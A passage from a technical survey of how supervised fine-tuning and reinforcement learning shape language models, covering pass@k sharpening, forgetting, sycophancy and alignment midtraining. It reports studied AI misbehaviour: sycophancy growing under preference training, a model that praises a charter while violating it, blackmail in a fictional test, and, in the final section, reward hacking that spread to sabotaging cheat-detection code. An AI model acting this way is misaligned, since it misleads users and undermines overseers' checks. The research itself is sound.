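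PEAR improved scores after a fixed amount of RL across several model sizes, but before RL it sometimes scored no better than ordinary SFT. In those cases, a team that judged SFT by its immediate score would have rejected PEAR. Another drawback, in principle, is that PEAR gives little weight to a difficult method if the policy can't yet continue any demonstration of it, even though that method may be the most useful one for it to learn.

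### When stronger SFT still helps

NVIDIA's *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion to Kang and colleagues, who name it among the works they dispute. Its developers strengthened SFT by collecting more problems and more solutions to each one. Models that were stronger after SFT generally stayed stronger after extensive RL, though the gaps between them narrowed considerably. This held when the developers chose a suitable sampling temperature, which kept the entropy of the temperature-adjusted distribution at about 0.3.

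The two results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the SFT scores rose for different reasons. NVIDIA added problems and solutions, which can teach the model new methods. When Kang and colleagues added examples for Mistral, the final score rose as well. The misleading SFT scores came mostly from repeating the same examples or selecting short ones, which makes the model more reliable on what it has already seen but teaches it few new methods. Limozin and colleagues' repaired SFT is consistent with this explanation. The optimizer bug had discarded most of each batch, and training on every example improved the model both before and after RL.

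Qwen3-4B-Base is the exception, where extra examples raised the SFT score but left the final score unchanged. It may already have been able to produce what the demonstrations taught. Yu and colleagues cite a similar result for models that reason about images, where SFT before RL helped weak base models and harmed strong ones. But no experiment here varied the strength of the base model while holding the data, the number of RL steps and the sampling temperature fixed. Temperature could matter a lot, because raising it restores some variety to an overconfident policy. Tuning it separately for each checkpoint would show how much of the damage from excessive SFT comes only from a lack of randomness in the samples.

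## Whether reward training adds abilities or selects among them

Reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's base model from 15.6% to 77.9%. A single-answer score can't show whether the model learned to solve new problems or became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities by measuring pass@k at large $k$. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) interprets sharpening, a rise in pass@1 but not in pass@k at large $k$, as a sign that RL has mainly shifted probability among solutions the base model could already produce. If the trained model solves problems that the base model failed with the same large number of samples, RL has expanded the range of problems it can solve.

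Suppose a starting model solves one problem with probability 0.40 and another with probability 0.10, and RL changes these to 0.80 and 0.005. The table gives the average pass@k over the two problems.

| Samples per problem | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 40.3% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 48.5% |
| 4 | 60.7% | 50.9% |
| 32 | 98.3% | 57.4% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 99.7% |

Single-sample success rises by 15 points while pass@32 falls by 41. But the model can still solve the second problem, because 1,024 samples almost always include a correct answer. A fall in pass@32 therefore shows only that some solutions have become rarer, and the model may still be able to produce them.

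### An earlier dispute in machine translation

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, argued that RL mostly raised the probability of words a translation model already favoured. They trained a German–English system with REINFORCE and a reward based on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The system's BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they gave every sample a reward of 1, whatever its quality, the score rose to 30.72.

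A constant reward has no effect on average, but it can change the policy in a short training run. Suppose the policy gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Sampling the likely word raises its score in proportion to 0.1, and sampling the unlikely word lowers the likely word's score in proportion to 0.9. These changes cancel over many samples. But training rarely samples from the same context more than a few times, and each sample has a 90% chance of raising the likely word's score, so that score rises in most contexts. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect.

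A simulation also tested REINFORCE on a choice among 30,715 tokens, only one of which was correct. Within 100,000 steps, the correct token became the most likely one only if it had started as the second most likely. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps. The simulation may exaggerate how hard it is for REINFORCE to promote unlikely tokens, because it gave half the full reward to the ten tokens that were most likely at the start, which encouraged the policy to stay with them.

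*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) found that the reward mattered much more when the model had something left to learn. The study ran RL on the IWSLT14 translation dataset from two starting models, one already trained on IWSLT14 and the other on a different dataset, WMT15. The table gives BLEU scores on IWSLT14 test sentences.

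| Method | Start trained on IWSLT14 | Start trained on WMT15 |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient with an average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |

The best method gained less than 0.6 points on familiar data and 6.7 on unfamiliar data, while a constant reward produced no notable gain on either. Choshen and colleagues used the same dataset for pretraining and RL, which matches the familiar-data case, where RL added little. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that sampling at a higher temperature moved more correct words out of the lowest ranks, so RL could promote unlikely words. They agreed that RL would fail from random weights. Supervised training on the IWSLT14 reference translations reached 29.38, still better than training with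 any of the rewards.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this question for reasoning models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions that other teams had trained by RL without SFT. The trained versions did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$.

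On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the RL model solved. In a training run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. All six RL algorithms they tried left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 during training raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large $k$. It also scored higher when they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, so a general loss of randomness explains only part of the gap.

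The coding experiments started from instruction-tuned or distilled models because RL directly from base models was unstable and less effective for coding. The pattern was the same, so sharpening is not limited to one kind of starting model. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed its base model across the whole pass@k curve. Imitating a stronger teacher can give a student solutions it would rarely find by sampling its own answers.

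As further evidence for sharpening, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu cite work in which sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution matched or outperformed RL. This suggests that better sampling can achieve much of what RL does, but it doesn't establish that every RL run only sharpens. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would eventually let a model do things its base model can't.

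### Ability or lucky guessing

When $k$ is large, a model has many chances to guess the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1%, but a pass@128 of 12% and a pass@1,024 of 64%. Guessing can also favour the base model in a comparison, because a model that gives many different wrong answers is more likely to hit the right number by accident than one that repeats the same wrong answer.

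Yue and colleagues checked whether rare correct answers came from valid reasoning by reading solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had a valid solution for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL model for 4 of 6. This suggests that the base model's rare correct answers often came from valid reasoning, though the AIME sample is tiny. The coding results are stronger evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by accident.

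In 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure that counts a correct mathematics answer only if a judge model also accepts the reasoning. By that measure, an RL-trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of its base on AIME even at large $k$. This weakens the case that RL narrowed what the model could solve in mathematics, but the result depends on the judge and does not address the coding results. Ordinary pass@k is still useful for studying RL, because a verifiable reward reinforces a lucky guess as much as a valid solution.

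### Which patterns RL amplifies

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) controlled what the base model had learned by pretraining models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and various mixtures of three sets of solved problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, in different styles, while OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in prose. The researchers could therefore tell from an answer's format which set it resembled.

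During PPO training on GSM8K, the models soon wrote nearly all their answers in a single format. One 150-million-parameter model made this shift in the first pass over the problems, when its accuracy also rose fastest. Near the end of training, pass@64 fell. This may be partly because a model that writes solutions in only one way has fewer routes to a correct answer.

RL did not always favour a model's most common format. One small model initially used the OpenMathInstruct1 format for 62% of its answers and TinyGSM for 28%, but after RL it used TinyGSM almost entirely. A second model, pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, started with similar shares but moved to OpenMathInstruct1 during RL. Its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start, and it ended up worse than the first model. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on all three datasets moved to prose, which had been its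 rarest format before RL.

Choosing a format accounted for only part of the improvement. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone also became more accurate under RL, and models trained on GSM8K questions improved on harder mathematics tests, so selection and learning can happen in the same run.

A KL penalty does not dependably preserve coverage. A penalty weight of 0.01 instead of 0.001 preserved some prose solutions and kept pass@64 stable without reducing final pass@1 much. But when Yue and colleagues added a penalty with a weight of 0.001 to a run that had none, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell sharply.

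### Lost variety in preference training

Most assistant requests have no single correct answer, so researchers measure the variety of responses instead of pass@k. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared SFT with RLHF on summarization and instruction following. The RLHF models performed better on inputs unlike their training data, but their responses to the same prompt varied much less.

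Part of the loss may come from the people who compare responses. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that raters tend to prefer familiar text. If this taste adds $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the reward, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_0(y)/\beta},$$

where $r_0$ is the rest of the reward. Suppose two replies are equally good and the reference model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 6 and the probabilities become about 92% and 8%. The policy has become less varied even though neither reply is better.

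Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the lost variety without retraining, by asking the model to list several responses with a probability for each. Those responses had become harder to obtain with an ordinary prompt, but the model could still produce them.

### Longer training and new combinations

NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) is the best-known counterexample to the claim that RL only sharpens abilities a model already has. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using a KL penalty and periodically resetting the reference model. The trained model learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed in every sample. But on several mathematics tests, where the starting model was already strong, pass@k at large $k$ stayed level or fell.

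*ProRL* shows that long RL can improve a model at large $k$ even after extensive imitation, provided the imitation left some tasks unsolved. Its starting model had imitated DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the paper does not show what long RL would do from a raw base model.

A model can also gain an ability by combining ones it already has. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who taught models functions such as $f$ and $g$ separately but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. RL then taught the models to combine the functions, and they could use what they had learned in new settings. This is hard to call selection, even though RL relied on skills the models already had.

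### Reward training at different points in pretraining

To test the role of the starting point, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained their own 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. They saved checkpoints from 4 billion tokens onwards and trained each one in several ways:

- RL directly from the checkpoint, using GRPO and 32 answers per question
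- SFT on one worked solution per question
- the same SFT, then RL on the same questions

Each run continued until its score levelled off, so a method should not score lower just because it started slowly. The first experiment used training questions similar to those in GSM8K.

After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@8 and pass@32 also rose. From 10 billion tokens onward, direct RL beat SFT on pass@1 and roughly matched SFT followed by RL. The checkpoints' scores before RL were measured with eight worked examples in the prompt, which gave their best results, so learning the answer format probably explains little of the gain.

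SFT greatly increased pass@32, but subsequent RL lowered it slightly while raising pass@1. Bansal and colleagues infer that sharpening arises when RL follows SFT, and that SFT limits exploration. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that RL had less to add after SFT because SFT had already made the gains that direct RL made by itself. Direct RL and SFT followed by RL reached about the same pass@32, both above the original checkpoint.

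Yue and colleagues also observed sharpening without a separate SFT stage, which counts against blaming SFT alone. A better explanation is that sharpening is most likely when earlier training, whether SFT or pretraining, has already covered the questions well. Zhao and colleagues' models were trained on millions of solved problems modelled on the GSM8K training set before RL began, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer's translation models gained least on data that earlier training had covered. This explanation would also fit *ProRL*, where the gains at large $k$ came mainly on tasks where the starting model did poorly. But no experiment varied prior exposure across all these settings, and Bansal and colleagues measured only up to $k=32$, where many of Yue and colleagues' base models had not yet overtaken their RL-trained versions.

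### Failed seeds and harder problems

The 18% result at 4 billion tokens comes from a favourable run. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), a February blog post on an earlier version of the paper, explains that the team ran four random seeds on the early checkpoints and reported the best. Some seeds failed to improve between 4 and 10 billion tokens, but this instability disappeared by about 10 billion. In one failed run at 4 billion tokens, the training reward looked almost the same as in a successful run, but pass@1 on GSM8K barely rose and pass@32 fell.

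Direct RL did less well on MATH, a set of competition problems. According to the blog post, it improved pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 by 5 to 10% but never caught up with SFT. A 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same 50 billion tokens started from higher scores but gained no more from RL than the 1-billion-parameter model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining made the gains much larger, and direct RL then matched SFT.

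The extra text included more than a billion tokens of solutions to MATH-style problems, written as conversations or programs. Direct RL therefore succeeded on MATH after more imitation, which took place during pretraining instead of SFT. This gives developers who can't change pretraining a reason to keep a supervised stage on hard problems.

### Many solutions to each problem

The training set had about 23 worked solutions per question on average. SFT on all of them gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 on GSM8K than direct RL or single-solution SFT followed by RL. Adding RL after this SFT gave the best pass@1. Varied demonstrations can therefore give a model coverage that its own attempts do not, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' result for distillation. Few developers have 23 good human solutions to every problem, though a stronger model could generate them.

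Bansal and colleagues also computed separate updates from SFT and RL at each step and averaged them. With one solution per question, this gave the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint they tested, but a lower pass@1 than SFT or direct RL. Limozin and colleagues argued for finishing SFT before RL based on average accuracy, so a developer who cares more about coverage might reasonably choose differently.

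A 1-billion-parameter model is small enough for researchers to control its pretraining and repeat RL from many checkpoints, which nobody outside a large company can do with a leading model. The experiment shows that RL without SFT can raise pass@32 and can work very early in pretraining, but not how often this happens in larger models. A model that starts at 2% can improve much more at every $k$ than one that already solves most of the test. The pretraining mix was also unusually rich in mathematics, and the team used only GRPO. Zhao and colleagues found that RL favoured different solution formats at 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so even the direction of an effect may change with size.

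### Predicting the gain before training

Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards. Qu proposes measuring two things before training. Full-solution support is the chance of finding a complete correct solution within a feasible number of samples. Primitive coverage measures whether the model can do each step separately. If $q_j$ is its success rate on step $j$, then

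$$\hat c(x)=\min_j q_j(x).$$

A model that performs three required steps correctly 99%, 95% and 40% of the time has a primitive coverage of 0.40, the rate for its weakest step. If a model has the required skills and already combines them correctly some of the time (support), Qu expects RL mainly to raise pass@1. If it has the skills but almost never combines them correctly, it may need examples of combinations before RL. If it lacks the skills, it probably needs more supervised training.

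Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. $F$ moves the first digit to the end, and $G$ adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying $F$ and then $G$ turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both $F$ and $G$. Qu gave small models different supervised training, then ran the same GRPO procedure with three seeds. The table gives average percentages on 150 new problems.

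| Model | Supervised training | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after | pass@64 before RL | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | $F$ and $G$ separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | The same, plus 100 combinations | 6.4 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | The same, plus 300 combinations | 75.1 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | $F$ and $G$ separately | 0 | 47.6 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | $F$ alone, plus 300 combinations | 0.3 | 17.2 | 3.3 | 37.6 |

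Qwen could perform both operations perfectly, but RL did not improve it until it had seen some examples that combined them. After 100 such examples, RL raised both pass@1 and pass@64, so it did more than make frequent successes reliable. After 300, RL raised pass@1 more than pass@64, because pass@64 was already high.

A model with a measured pass@64 of zero can still have rare successes, frequent enough for RL to start learning. Gemma started at zero on the test and still improved, which seems to contradict the need for initial support. But Qu found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 RL training problems at least once in 64 tries. If it solved each of those only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, the test's 9,600 samples would have included no successes about 64% of the time.

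The evidence for primitive coverage is weaker. The Qwen model trained on $F$ and 300 combinations failed the separate test of $G$, yet used $G$ correctly in some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support does. Primitive coverage would also be harder to measure on ordinary mathematics problems, because a solution may divide into steps in several ways.

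## Which traits of the starting model survive reward training

Pass@k measures the starting model's ability to do a task. The model's weights also hold everything else it learned by imitation, including facts about other subjects, errors copied from bad examples, and dispositions such as agreeing with users or admitting mistakes. Reward training changes the weights, so it can change any of these, even when no reward depends on them.

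### Traits the reward ignores and traits it favours

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a first prediction. Let $T$ be a trait that some responses to a prompt have and others lack. Adding up the formula over the responses that have it gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(T)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(T)}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid T\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

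If responses with the trait earn the same rewards as responses without it, the ratio is 1 and the trait stays equally common. For example, if 30% of a model's solutions open with a polite phrase, and these are correct as often as the rest, the share is still 30% at the optimum.

Suppose 30% of a model's solutions check their arithmetic, and 80% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta=0.2$, checking rises to 46% of solutions, even though the reward depends only on the answer. Rewarding a trait directly can increase it much more. If a reward model adds 0.2 whenever a response agrees with the user, and $\beta=0.1$, a model that agreed 30% of the time will agree 76% of the time.

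The formula treats each response separately, but in a real network, with its shared parameters, reinforcing one behaviour can also change others.

### Sycophancy before and after RLHF

Sycophancy means telling users what they seem to want to hear. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic measured it in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) by having a fictional user describe their views and then ask a question that people disagree about. Models with 52 billion parameters gave the answer that matched the user's views more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language research. The rate was about the same before and after RLHF, so RLHF neither created nor removed the habit in these models.

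In 2023, however, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist ran part of the same test on OpenAI's base models and found almost no sycophancy at any size. Nostalgebraist did find it in text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with SFT on highly rated responses and no RL, so imitation can also introduce sycophancy.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues investigated the cause of sycophancy in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). In Anthropic's published comparisons, agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of RL, and some forms of sycophancy increased during training. This fits the formula, since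 preference rewards somewhat favour agreement and the final level depends on how much of it the starting model had.

### An unrewarded trait can drift

A pass-or-fail reward doesn't measure whether a model admits its failures. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B to admit when its answer to a Countdown puzzle was wrong. They then ran the same 300 steps of GRPO 20 times, rewarding only correct solutions and using no KL penalty.

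On average, the habit of admitting failure survived RL. The model admitted 67.7% of its failures before RL and 62.8% afterwards, with ten runs ending above the starting rate and ten below. But individual runs ended anywhere from 25.7% to 90.3%, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%. Even changing only how the computer split each batch, which affects nothing except rounding, produced admission rates from 18.6% to 84.8%.

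The phrase "Thanks for the question" drifted in the same way. When nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should use it, its frequency after RL ranged from 0 to 90%. When a marker in the prompt did determine it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. "Unrewarded traits persist" is therefore a statement about the average of many runs, and a developer usually has only one. (The mixed-language reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero is another trait that the reward left alone.)

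The reward has some effect on admissions, because they appear only in failed answers, which GRPO makes less likely. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the words of the admission from this effect raised the rate by 19 points but did not reliably narrow the spread. Penalizing departures from the reference model on failed, well-formed answers did narrow it, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved fewer puzzles. Feng and colleagues also found wide variation at 7 and 32 billion parameters, though the share of puzzles solved also varied more at those sizes.

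### Forgetting under SFT and under RL

The reward also doesn't measure knowledge of unrelated subjects. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much of this knowledge SFT and RL destroy. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and the robot model OpenVLA on picking up a can in a simulator. For RL, they used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with each method, varying the settings, so they could compare SFT and RL at the same score on the new task. They measured forgetting with six general tests for the language model and with drawer-opening and drawer-closing tasks for the robot.

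The old scores stayed almost level under RL as the new score rose, but they fell under SFT, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small gain in the new score came with a large drop in the old ones. Bansal and colleagues found the same difference with their own 1-billion-parameter model: SFT lowered its scores on general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while RL barely lowered them.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. To test this thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how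 far the weights had moved explained 34 to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

RL tends to produce a small divergence because it starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, using one wording 36% of the time and another 4%. The nearest policy that is always correct keeps the two wordings in the same proportion and is $\log(1/0.4)\approx 0.9$ nats from the original model. SFT on demonstrations that all use the rarer wording leads to an equally accurate policy $\log(1/0.04)\approx 3.2$ nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealized policy gradient with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the nearest perfect policy. Their proof uses the divergence from the trained model to the original, as the usual KL penalty does, but the best predictor of forgetting is the divergence in the opposite direction.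 Both directions predicted forgetting well in the image experiment, so the mismatch may not matter much.

If the divergence determines how much a model forgets, SFT on suitable data should cause as little forgetting as RL, and it did. The classifier forgot less when trained on the correct labels closest to its original behaviour than it had under RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL.

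Researchers disagree about why RL causes less forgetting than SFT. Song Lai and colleagues also found this effect in 2025 and, according to Shenfeld and colleagues, attribute it to negative examples, the wrong answers that RL makes less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry task. A model trained with REINFORCE on only its own correct answers forgot as little as one trained with GRPO, while a model trained with SimPO on wrong answers written by another model forgot about as much as one trained with SFT. These results favour Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation, but they come from one task and one 3-billion-parameter model.

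RL can still cause a lot of forgetting. InstructGPT got worse at reading comprehension during RL, and a stronger KL penalty did not fully prevent this. A learned reward on open-ended requests puts more pressure on the policy to change than a pass-or-fail check on a narrow task does. Nobody has tested whether the KL relationship holds for the largest models.

### Which errors in the demonstrations RL repaired

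A starting policy may also have learned mistakes. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, planted errors in the worked solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They first sorted a small model's wrong answers into six types: a miscalculation, an invented number, the wrong operation, a number used in the wrong place, an extra step and a missing step. A program then inserted one type of error into a solution and carried it through to the final answer.

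They varied the share of corrupted solutions from 10% to 100% and put the error in either the first or the last equation. In some versions, they paired incorrect working with the correct answer, or correct working with an incorrect answer. They fine-tuned the base model OLMo-2-1B on each of the 361 resulting datasets, then ran GRPO on the original problems, rewarding correct answers. The table shows pass@2 as a percentage.

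| Supervised stage | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0 |
| Correct solutions | 43.6 | 60.7 |
| Every solution corrupted, average | 13.8 | about 60 |
| 8 three-line examples with correct sums | not given | 60.9 |
| 8 three-line examples with wrong sums | not given | 69.3 |

RL repaired all six types of error. After RL, the model trained on the worst corrupted dataset scored 1.8 points below the one trained on correct solutions. Even an SFT model with a pass@2 of about 0.04% recovered. This was probably easier than the task facing the models that never learned a film quotation from a starting rate of 0.3%, because the datasets that did the most damage on average paired sound reasoning with a wrong answer. A policy trained on them would need to change only its last line. The runs were also long, at 40,000 steps of 8 answers each.

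Without SFT, RL did not make up for the missing format. The policy's solutions were badly laid out, and the test accepted only answers in one exact form. Misra and colleagues never corrupted the layout, so their experiment can't show whether RL would repair a bad layout.

RL also did not remove whatever held back the models trained on full GSM8K solutions. After RL, nearly all the models trained on only a few three-line sums scored higher than every model trained on full solutions, by up to 9 points. Misra and colleagues suggest that longer training on detailed solutions narrowed what the policy explored, which agrees with the studies of excessive SFT. But final scores for the two sets of eight examples differed by 8 points, and the set with wrong sums did better, so chance may account for a good part of the short-sum models' advantage.

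They also report no correlation between scores before and after RL. The 361 models trained on GSM8K solutions had nearly the same scores after RL, so there was little variation for the earlier scores to predict. With a clean reward, a small model and easy problems, wrong reasoning in the demonstrations did little lasting harm. A learned reward that shared the demonstrators' mistakes would not push the model to correct them.

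### Dispositions from text about AI

Developers would like some traits to survive, and several groups have tried to instill them before post-training begins. In an early attempt, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomek Korbak and colleagues scored passages of the pretraining text for toxicity, leaked personal details or badly formatted code, and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one. The model trained on both kinds and was then prompted with the "good" marker. This reduced unwanted output by up to tenfold and worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback. The models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and the study did not run RLHF on them afterwards.

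In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves the way its training text portrays AI systems. They compared models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. Some were trained on added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which an AI in a high-stakes situation behaved well, and others on documents in which it behaved badly. Each model then had to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action. The model trained on ordinary data chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 51% for the model given documents about bad behaviour and 9% for the model given documents about good behaviour. On questions from textbooks, for which they had written no documents, the documents about good behaviour reduced the rate of harmful choices from 40% to 6%.

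All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time and the model trained on good documents 9%. The model trained on documents about bad behaviour also ended up better than the ordinary one, so those documents did no lasting harm. Tice and colleagues did not test RL.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a post from March 2026, added that stage. Midtraining is further training on documents between pretraining and post-training. OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good or bad documents, then applied SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The models trained on good and bad documents still differed in the expected direction on Tice and colleagues' questions, though by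 less. In more realistic conversations they mostly behaved similarly, and on one benchmark the model trained on bad documents did better. On agentic tasks, neither kind of document changed the average score significantly. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because in both the effect survived on questions that resembled the documents.

Anthropic reports a more durable effect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. A model of Claude Haiku's class kept the improvement through RL, but that RL used only tasks that reward harmless behaviour, so it encouraged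 the same behaviour as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues also applied these methods to production models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, but alongside many other changes. OpenAI used different documents and different RL tasks, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, deliberately varied the later training. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages. Some were first trained on documents about dispatchers who followed a fictional charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who always picked the cheapest crew. All the models then had SFT on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. In tests where the charter required a different crew, GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time after training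 on the charter documents and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on the cheapest-crew documents.

That preference was fragile. Replacing 2% of the SFT examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut charter-following from 90% to 13%. The model endorsed the charter in conversation as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

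RL weakened the effect even without conflicting examples. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after SFT but by only 8 after GRPO without written reasoning. With written reasoning, a moderate advantage shrank slightly over 256 steps. The model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew. The reward was the same for either motive, so the formula for ignored traits would predict that the preference persists. The preference may have weakened because comparing prices is easier than applying several rules, so the price-based policy makes fewer mistakes and earns more reward. Baines and colleagues did not test this, and most of their results come from one run per setting.

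The developer's choice of later task also affects which traits survive. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) used midtraining to give one 8-billion-parameter model a concern for animals. Later training on coding preserved that concern, while training on general helpfulness weakened it considerably, and GRPO on a separate helpfulness dataset tended to do the same. Helpfulness data covers many more situations in which the concern could affect the answer than coding data does. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behaviour and affects pretrained behaviour much less, but the 2% result shows that very little contrary data may be needed when it bears on the same choice.

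### When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

A trait can also grow because the starting model associates it with something that is rewarded. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic describe a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with RL on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where those tricks worked. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to do other harmful things that were not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. In 12% of attempts at one test, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating.

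Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable reduced its other misbehaviour by 75 to 90%, though it still cheated more than 99% of the time.

One possible explanation is that rewarding a behavior also reinforces the traits correlated with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the characters a base model can imitate are ill-intentioned, and that these cheat half the time while the others cheat 2% of the time. Ill-intentioned characters then produce 57% of the attempts that cheat, so rewarding cheating makes them much more common. If the prompt permits cheating, well-intentioned characters may also cheat half the time. Ill-intentioned characters then produce only 5% of the attempts that cheat, and rewarding cheating doesn't make them more common. This matches the result, since the reward was the same in both cases and only what cheating implied about the character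 had changed.

Ordinary RLHF with chat prompts made the model behave well in conversations like those it was trained on, but the misbehaviour persisted when the model acted as an agent. More varied safety training worked better. Anthropic has not published the model's size, and the researchers deliberately supplied the knowledge of how to cheat, so the experiment does not show how often such misbehaviour would arise in an ordinary training run.
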